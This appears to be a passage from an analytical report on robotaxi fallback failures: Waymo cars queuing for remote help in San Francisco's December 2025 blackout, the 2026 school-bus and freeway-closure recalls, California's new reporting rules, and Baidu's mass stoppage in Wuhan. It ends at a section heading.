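Experience may also lead operators to underestimate the danger. Suppose each intervention on a bypassed machine has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury. At 15 interventions a shift and 220 shifts a year, an operator has about a 97% chance of getting through a year unhurt, but about a 73% chance of at least one serious injury over a 40-year career. If each bypass saves 90 seconds, the firm gains 2,500 hours of work, less than a year and a half of one person's working time, for every serious injury to an operator, such as the loss of a hand.

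## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: when a fleet asks for help all at once

A nearby worker can usually restart a stopped factory robot, but the cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have no driver. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request for advice to a remote assistant. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune, and many traffic lights went dark. So many Waymo cars sent requests that evening that the answers came late, and some cars stood at junctions until they received them.

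### A check that usually takes seconds

Drivers learn to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo programs its cars to do the same, but a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. They had worked well in smaller outages.

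Companies differ in what their vehicles do if nobody answers a request for help. Aurora (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that its driverless lorries make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car at a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant replies. Waymo told Markey in a letter that replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve most of their requests before anyone replies.

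By the cost rule, a check is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents an accident, multiplied by the harm of the accident, outweighs the delay. For one car, a ten-second check is easy to justify. If the answer takes ten minutes, the chance has to be 60 times as high to justify the same check, but Waymo's cars kept waiting for confirmation as the delay grew.

Most of these waits were probably nuisance stops, in which the light was dark but the car could have crossed safely without advice. Waymo declined to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote advice changes what a car does, so nobody outside the company can say how many accidents the checks prevent. Assistants also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

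### How the queue grows

The following numbers are invented. While moving, each car in a blackout reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one signal in four, so it sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. Ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute.

If the blackout affects 60 cars, they send three requests a minute and get answers almost at once. If it affects 600 cars, they send 30 a minute, ten more than the assistants can answer. After ten minutes, about 80 cars are waiting, and a new request waits four minutes for a reply. After half an hour, about 155 cars are waiting, and the wait is nearly eight minutes.

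If requests kept arriving at 30 a minute, the wait would grow without limit. But a waiting car can't reach another junction, so requests arrive more slowly as more cars stop. The queue levels off when a third of the fleet is standing still, because the 400 cars still driving send exactly 20 requests a minute.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Time to get an answer |
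|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | One or two | 30 seconds |
| 600 | 30 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 1,200 | 60 | 800 | 40 minutes |

With ten assistants, every car beyond the first 400 joins the queue. Doubling the fleet from 600 to 1,200 therefore quadruples both the number of stranded cars and the wait. A company that tested this rule with 60 cars would not have seen the problem.

With 600 cars, doubling the number of assistants would prevent the queue. Having the cars request help at only one signal in ten would also prevent it, by cutting requests to 12 a minute. The company could also take more than 200 cars off the road, but it would have to act early because cars heading to a depot still have to cross dark junctions.

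The order in which cars get answers also matters. If three cars are waiting in the same lane and the third gets its answer first, it still can't move. By the time the lane clears, the junction may have changed enough that the car needs advice again. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some Waymo cars were blocking others during the blackout. Before Waymo had given its explanation, he speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

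### Noon to midnight

Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency drew on emergency records for its reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals are out |
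| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stationary Waymo car on the way |
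| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of incidents involving robotaxis |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

The two accounts of the afternoon differ. Waymo said that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first few hours, but the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems began almost immediately. Both may be right, because the car at the substation may have stopped for some reason other than a dark signal, and a few blocked streets might not have stood out in Waymo's fleet-wide figures.

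The reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service. This fits the queueing example, since the cars still had to get through the dark junctions to park or reach a depot. Some people may also have waited before reporting a car that had been stuck since before 5:55.

### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the outage area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppage events. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which in some cases had parked out of the way of traffic.

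The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 manual retrievals. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved cars in two other cases. City records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents.

SFCTA and KQED also described the 1,593 events as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But only 829 cars were in the area, so each stopped about twice on average.

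Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure and the 1,593 stoppages count different things, so their ratio, 23%, is not the share of dark signals at which cars got stuck. According to Waymo, some stoppages had nothing to do with a dark signal. A car might have stopped because of congestion, another driver's erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle in front. One delay could also have produced five stoppages if a car waited at a junction with four more behind it.

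The 7,000 figure covers successful crossings. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed could appear in both totals, while a towed car would appear only among the stoppages. A car that waited 90 seconds would not count as a stoppage. San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected that much shorter stops can cause long queues and contribute to accidents when the signals are out. The alliance represents Waymo's competitors, but its point is sound.

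Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January Waymo's representative refused to give the commission the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the number voluntarily but still claimed that such data are confidential.

Several figures remained confidential:

- the number of requests for confirmation and how long the answers took
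- how long the stoppages lasted and where they happened
- how many cars stalled at dark signals while they waited for an answer

The durations would probably be the most useful data for judging the harm. At the two-minute minimum, 1,593 stoppages add up to 53 hours. If the average was ten minutes, the total was 266 hours. Locations also matter, because a car waiting outside a fire station can do far more harm than one on a quiet side street. Waymo argued that publishing more data could expose trade secrets and passengers' private information. The privacy concern seems weaker for a list of only the time, place and duration of each stop, although even that might reveal something about a trip that ended at someone's home.

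### Ambulances, buses and a busy hotline

The clearest example of harm to other people is the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, but SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient. Firefighters set out for a fire at 5:32 pm. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked a second. A dispatcher who had called Waymo to get the car moved was still on hold at 5:53.

Between about 3 and 8 pm, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had become a second overloaded queue, which tied up dispatchers who also answer emergency calls. A state law passed in 2024 set a 30-second limit for reaching a human operator, effective July 2026.

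The transport agency identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. These counts leave out complaints that gave no location, and the agency said its staff had been too busy to record every incident.

The city warned that it was hard to separate the effects of stranded Waymo robotaxis from those of the outage itself, and that its records were never meant for that purpose. Its emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and most had nothing to do with automated vehicles. The fire department's calls rose by 58%, partly because people were trapped in lifts. Human drivers were also stuck in gridlock.

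A comparison with the previous Saturday can't separate them either. It shows that reports of robotaxi incidents rose sevenfold, but not how many buses or ambulances would have been late if all 829 cars had been in their depots. Individual cases are better evidence, because dispatch records can link a delay to a specific car.

### Koopman's diagnosis

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He also thought the company should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

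Waymo largely accepted the first point. Its incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, told the city's supervisors that the company did not perform well, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But the software and its management are hard to separate, because the cars correctly followed a rule that Waymo had kept while its fleet grew.

The number of remote staff alone may not explain the backlog. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. At the time of the blackout, the fleet had more than 2,500 cars, but Waymo has not said how many assistants were working that evening.

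A rough calculation suggests that 70 assistants should have been plenty. The 7,000 crossings over the 11 hours from noon average about 11 a minute. If cars had requested confirmation at every crossing, and each answer had taken an assistant 30 seconds, five or six assistants could have kept up. Even if all 7,000 crossings had come within two hours, about 30 assistants would have been enough.

The real requests must therefore have taken much longer to answer, come in sharper bursts or reached fewer assistants than assumed here. Assistants may have found chaotic junctions hard to assess, and each can answer only the types of request that Waymo has certified them for. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, or requests about traffic jams as well as dark signals. The total of 7,000 also leaves out junctions that cars failed to cross. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number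 of requests and the response times.

City supervisors were more concerned about where the assistants work, because about half are in the Philippines. Their location probably mattered little in the blackout. A message typically takes 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and an overseas assistant, compared with 0.15 seconds for one in the United States, and that difference is negligible when a car has been waiting for minutes.

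#### When to suspend the service

Waymo gave two reasons for not suspending its service sooner. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Cooper said that company protocol was to get riders to their destinations, and Waymo also found that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. The first reason explains why Waymo didn't cancel trips in progress, but Waymo could have finished those trips and refused new ones. The second reason is more persuasive for the early afternoon, when a short outage might have ended before a suspension did much good.

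Suspending service too early also causes harm. If robotaxis can handle the blackout, taking hundreds of them off the road leaves people with fewer ways to get around. Fortune interviewed a man who needed a car to the airport because the blackout had closed his train station. Suspension is therefore another fallback with a trigger threshold, but it applies to the whole fleet and a person decides when to use it.

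Remote staff's workload could serve as an earlier trigger. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors this workload in real time and can make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

Waymo and the city disagree about who should make the decision. The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow. In comments reproduced in the trade union SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Waymo opposed uniform requirements and argued that the operator should decide how to run its fleet in an emergency. Waymo has the best information about its own queue, but it loses fares when it suspends service, and waiting too long mostly hurts other road users.

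Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants rules to ensure that backup remote staff are available during a catastrophic failure. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The queueing example supports such requirements, since the number of stranded cars can grow much faster than the fleet. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, when thousands of stationary robotaxis could block the roads that rescuers need.

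### Is waiting in a live lane a safe fallback?

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, questions whether a car that pauses in an active traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. His argument concerns the automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over when it reaches its limits.

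Smith argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it "would simply pause in an active lane" in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. Level 3 would be a significant demotion for Waymo's cars, which the company describes as fully autonomous. Smith has urged SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

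A car that pauses at a junction for five seconds to wait for confirmation arguably hasn't fallen back to anything, because it is still driving and the law requires a stop there anyway. The argument is much weaker if the car stays there for five minutes while the junction is clear, or stops in the middle of it, as some did. Fortune reported that other drivers had to swerve around those cars.

California's definition of a minimal risk condition is open to the same dispute. A car waiting at a junction is stable and stopped, but whether this lowers the risk of a crash depends on what else the car could have done. Stopping may be safer than crossing blindly but more dangerous than crossing carefully or pulling over. Without the times and places of the 1,593 stoppages, nobody outside Waymo and the commission can judge how many would fail Smith's test.

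If a Waymo car loses contact with remote assistance, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. During the blackout, many cars apparently still had a connection but were waiting for a person to respond, so a slow answer could leave a car in a worse place than a lost connection would have.

One remedy would be a time limit. If a car got no answer within, say, 30 seconds, it could look for somewhere to pull over, as Aurora's lorries do. This would be harder in San Francisco than on a freeway, because parked cars line many streets and a robotaxi might have to cross the dark junction to find a space. The company would also need to know that the car could cross safely without advice, and if it could, the original request for help might have been unnecessary.

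### Letting the cars proceed "more decisively"

Waymo's main fix was to tell its cars when they are in a blackout. Staff can now mark an affected region, and the company says this information lets cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the March hearing that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark traffic lights.

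This information could help because it changes the base rate. As an invented example, suppose that a camera image with no visible light is 100 times as likely if the signal is dark as it is if the signal is working, perhaps with a lorry blocking the view. If one signal in 1,000 is normally dark, the chance that this one is dark is only about 9%, so the car has good reason to request help. In a blackout where nine signals in ten are dark, the same image makes the chance 99.9%, so the car can stop requesting help with the signal, even with the same cameras.

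Information that a signal is dark doesn't show whether other drivers will take turns. An assistant might have noticed that a police officer was directing traffic or that a driver was about to ignore the four-way stop. Removing the check therefore cuts unneeded stops, but the car may miss some of these conditions. The Taxi Workers Alliance cited social media posts from the night of the blackout that described Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping and narrowly missing other vehicles. Such posts are weak evidence, but they describe the kind of error that more decisive driving could make worse.

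Marking a blackout also does not help in other emergencies that affect many cars at once. In November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with heavy rain and unusually high tides forecast, Waymo agreed to pause service before the storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

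## Waymo in 2026: regulators respond to both stalled cars and missed hazards

Ten days before its cars stalled in the San Francisco blackout, Waymo filed a recall because they had stopped for school buses and then driven on too soon. Over the following year, officials criticised the cars both for standing still in traffic and for driving into places they should have avoided. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept entering construction zones.

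### Moving off too soon

Drivers in the United States generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo programs its cars to do this and to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

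This began when Waymo released new software in August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour that autumn, and there were no collisions. In November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise waiting for the bus.

The fault was in how the stop ended. The warehouse cart stays stopped until a worker releases it, which is safe but slow. A robotaxi has to determine for itself when the reason for stopping is gone, so it needs a second threshold for starting again. If that threshold is too easy to meet, the car can detect a danger, stop for it and then drive into it.

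A second recall, in November 2026, concerned a similar error. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

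In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed it. Either the update was incomplete or the cars were also passing buses for some other reason.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The table combines the construction-zone entries from Waymo's June 2026 recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) with those in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

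| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported entries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | 8 |
| 9 November | Probably near Burlingame, south of San Francisco | 3 |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones marking off a closed lane. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

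According to Waymo's filing, the cars in the May entries may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. Suppose a lorry brakes sharply and the car swerves between the cones into a lane that looks empty. Better cameras would help if the software had not detected the cones, but not if it had detected them and treated the closed lane as the lesser danger.

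The June update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which is a milder fallback than stopping and less disruptive if there is no construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Bay Area service was still about to resume at the end of July.

Waymo's cars began driving into closed-off areas again in October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars drove into a coned-off area three days later.

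Fifteen of the 24 reported entries happened on three days. The cars run much the same software, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next will probably fail too. Three flame detectors facing the same glare have the same common-cause problem. So if Waymo detects the first entry quickly, staff can direct the rest of the fleet away from the site, even before engineers know what went wrong.

Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 6 November and the Burlingame entries to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both in the following week, which better fits the 9 November entries in the recall filing.

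### Off the freeways

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, six days before the order became public. The DMV said the company's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

Under the rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, an imminent hazard exists when there is a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur or get worse unless the DMV restricts or stops operations before finishing its investigation. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the closed-lane incidents, but they could still meet this test because it doesn't require that anyone has already been hurt.

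The test resembles the cost rule applied to a whole fleet, weighing lost service against the danger to road workers. Stalled cars could also meet the test, since a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can make a patient's injury worse. But the DMV's stated concern in November was cars in motion.

The April rules allowed the DMV to take this fairly narrow action. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Now it can also limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the weather or the hours, or require a test driver. A regulator that can only suspend or revoke a permit has good reason to hesitate, as does a designer whose only fallback is an emergency stop.

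Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept its surface-street service running and continued freeway tests with trained staff in the cars. On 19 November it filed the recalls for closed lanes and manual traffic control, and Rivers reports that each appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

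Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its overall record, which it says includes 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence about this problem, because it averages over all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, and the company had carried the public on freeways for only a year, with long interruptions. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it lifts the restriction. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo said it was working with the state to resume service.

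### Did more decisive driving cause the entries?

After the blackout, Waymo said its cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". No public evidence shows that this change caused the later incidents in which its cars drove through cones and entered freeways.

Waymo's disclosures point mostly to other causes. In its June filing, Waymo blames poor recognition and too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The second is misplaced caution. The blackout update concerned dark traffic lights, which freeway lanes don't have. The traffic break is harder to interpret. The car may have been trying to pass slow vehicles, or its software may have failed to recognise what the police were doing.

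The best evidence on the other side is the school-bus recall, in which a feature meant to keep cars from getting in the way made them drive on when they should have waited. This shows that the mechanism is real, though in a different setting. The feature had worked until Waymo changed another part of the software, so outsiders can't rule out a connection on freeways. Waymo could settle the question by running the old and new versions on recordings of the same closures, as Uber did with its sensor data from the Tempe crash.

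### What California now counts

The DMV began drafting its new rules in 2024, well before the blackout. Until then, the DMV had learned of immobilised cars only through social media and the news, according to the Assembly's briefing. The rules replace disengagement reports with four kinds of data.

| Report | What it covers | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
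| System failure | A malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) by braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Mileage | Total vehicle miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

A company reporting an immobilisation must give the road's speed limit, how many minutes passed before a person drove the car, and what staff tried before that. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of its cars were immobilised at once. These details would have answered many of the questions the blackout left open.

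But most of the 1,593 blackout stoppages would not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Remote advice does not count as remote driving, so a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for an answer, then leaves on its own, is not immobilised under this definition. At most about 64 stoppages would count, and probably fewer, because some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way.

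The failure reports have a different gap because, as the briefing describes them, they cover cases in which a test driver took over, and a commercial robotaxi has no test driver. A car that enters a closed lane also may not have malfunctioned in the usual sense if every component worked and the software misjudged the scene.

A false alarm can also cause a system failure. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai, another self-driving company, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the briefing, a diagnostic check meant to catch dangerous faults could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The automated system shut down, leaving nobody and nothing driving the car, which crashed within 2.5 seconds.

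#### Braking reports

Hard braking matters because other drivers often run into automated vehicles from behind. The briefing cites research that found 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many followed unneeded braking, but the new reports could help establish this. In them, the company must give the location, the kind of object that seemed to trigger the braking and how much speed the car lost.

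The threshold is high, at twice the deceleration allowed in the US false-activation tests for automatic emergency braking, so a car could slow sharply for a shadow without producing a report. The reports also cover both necessary and unnecessary braking, so a company could lower its total either by reducing false alarms or by limiting how hard its cars brake, as Uber did. The requirement applies only to testing permits, so it leaves out the commercial service, where most of the unneeded braking that affects paying passengers would occur.

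#### The two-minute order

During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company remove its cars from the streets. The new rules give local emergency officials a more formal method, an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area a company's vehicles must leave or avoid. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

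The two-minute limit applies to sending that instruction, and the cars may take much longer to get out. A car that is waiting for a remote assistant, or stuck behind one that is, can't leave even after it gets a new destination. The order would therefore work best early in an emergency, before a queue has formed.

It would also do little to prevent the freeway entries. The rules define an emergency as something sudden and unexpected, which excludes most planned roadworks. A traffic break is hard to mark on a map because it moves along the road with the patrol cars. To avoid these hazards, the car has to recognise them, or the company has to know about the closure in advance.

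### When stops are easier to count than near misses

People notice a stalled car because it stays in place, often with a queue behind it. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone is soon gone, and unless a worker or police officer reports it, the company may have the only record. Waymo found the first of its school-bus violations through its own monitoring, and police had issued no citation for it.

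This difference can distort a company's decisions. In an invented example, an engineer adjusts a fleet's software so that cars continue more often when it is uncertain. The change prevents 200 immobilisations a year but causes 20 additional entries into closed lanes, none of which ends in a crash. By the cost rule, the change is worthwhile only if an entry is less than ten times as bad as an immobilisation, and most people would think it is worse than that. The DMV's new reports would show the drop in immobilisations but not the additional lane entries.

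Koopman and Osyk had warned of a similar incentive in the old disengagement reports. The new reports are at least easier to check, because other people can confirm that a car was immobilised on the road, whereas a disengagement often depended on a test driver's judgment.

Other rules create the opposite incentive. Companies must report crashes. They must also report safety defects to NHTSA, which is partly why the freeway entries became public. The freeway restriction probably harmed Waymo far more than a bad immobilisation figure would have, and the DMV imposed it without waiting for an injury. A company that considers only the monthly reports would therefore take a large risk. But these incentives depend on someone discovering the missed hazard.

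Since January 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notices could provide a rough count of missed hazards, but only those an officer witnesses. According to the briefing, the notices carry no specified penalty, and police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on the company to forward them.

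#### Rates need the right mileage

The mileage reports are an improvement. If a fleet has 100 immobilisations in 10 million miles one year and 150 in 20 million miles the next, the total rises by half, but the rate falls by a quarter, from 10 to 7.5 per million miles. Without the mileage, a growing company with a falling rate could look worse than a shrinking company whose rate hasn't improved.

Total mileage is less useful for calculating rates of events that can happen only on certain roads. Hard-braking reports cover roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, so a fair rate would use the miles driven on those roads. For closed freeway lanes, the rate should use freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures the cars encountered. Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries but gives neither figure, so readers cannot tell from it how often the cars handled a closure correctly or whether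 human drivers on the same freeways do better.

Flooding shows why regulators need to count both missed hazards and stalled cars. Earlier in 2026, Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road that it could not cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the event. The traffic jams in San Francisco's flooded streets in November were the opposite problem, though no public evidence shows that the recall's remedy caused them. A regulator who counted only one type of error could have missed one of these problems.

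Regulators could count some missed hazards without relying on witnesses. Road agencies keep records of planned closures, and robotaxi companies record where their cars drive. The DMV could require companies to compare these records every month and report each time a car entered a closed area, along with the number of closures their cars passed correctly. This would not catch every near miss, since closure schedules don't list traffic breaks, but it would cover the kind of error that led to the freeway restriction.

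## Wuhan 2026 and San Francisco 2023: stops and pull-overs that created danger

A robotaxi can endanger people by stopping in traffic or by trying to pull over. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in fast traffic, when they probably should have left the traffic lanes. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. It should have stayed where it was, but it tried to pull over and dragged her along the road.

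Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, explain that designers usually treat stopping as safe because a vehicle that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. This reasoning assumes that the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle, which is difficult on a fast road.

### Stranded on Wuhan's elevated roads

The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Witnesses and passengers described cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)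 attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic police officer.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

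Police said nobody was injured. The evidence of collisions comes mainly from online videos, which according to Wang showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) also describes a clip that appeared to show a highway collision.

#### A false alarm or a real failure?

Police initially attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and continued to investigate. Baidu had made no public statement when the first reports appeared, and a customer service representative told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that they knew of no widespread malfunction. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. This is an outside expert's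 opinion, but it fits the message in Lu's car.

These accounts do not show whether a false alarm or a real failure triggered the stops. If the cars had lost their connection and Baidu had programmed them to stop without one, their monitors correctly detected a failure. The stops could still have been nuisance stops if the cars were able to drive safely without a connection for a few more minutes. If a faulty server had reported a working connection as down, the alarms were false. The failure may also have disabled the driving software itself, leaving the cars unable to continue.

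Lu's experience is weak evidence against the last explanation, at least for his car. The car left the main carriageway once the in-car SOS system responded, so it could apparently still move. Waymo says its cars can look for a place to pull over after losing contact with remote staff, and the Wuhan cars might have been safer with a similar rule.

#### Why they stopped together

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. On average one car stops each evening, and six or more stop on only about one evening in 1,700. Now suppose the cars never break down individually, but all of them stop when a shared server fails, which happens on one evening in 1,000. Each car is as reliable as before, and the average is still one stopped car per evening. But the city typically goes years without a stoppage, and then all 1,000 cars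 stop on the same evening.

The same common-cause problem limits the benefit of extra sensors in a process plant. A second server would help if one machine broke, but perhaps not if both ran the same faulty update. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, give the example of nuclear plants, which need backup generators of different designs as well as extra ones.

The shared cause can also be weather. Tandon and colleagues describe severe weather in Austin in 2024, when several robotaxis pulled over at once and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, though each may have responded correctly to the conditions.

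A few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving. Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) reports that companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to more cities. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the authorities also required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Limiting fleet size reduces the number of cars that one fault can strand but does not make the fault less likely, so the value of the pause depends on whether those reviews examine what the cars have in common.

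### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

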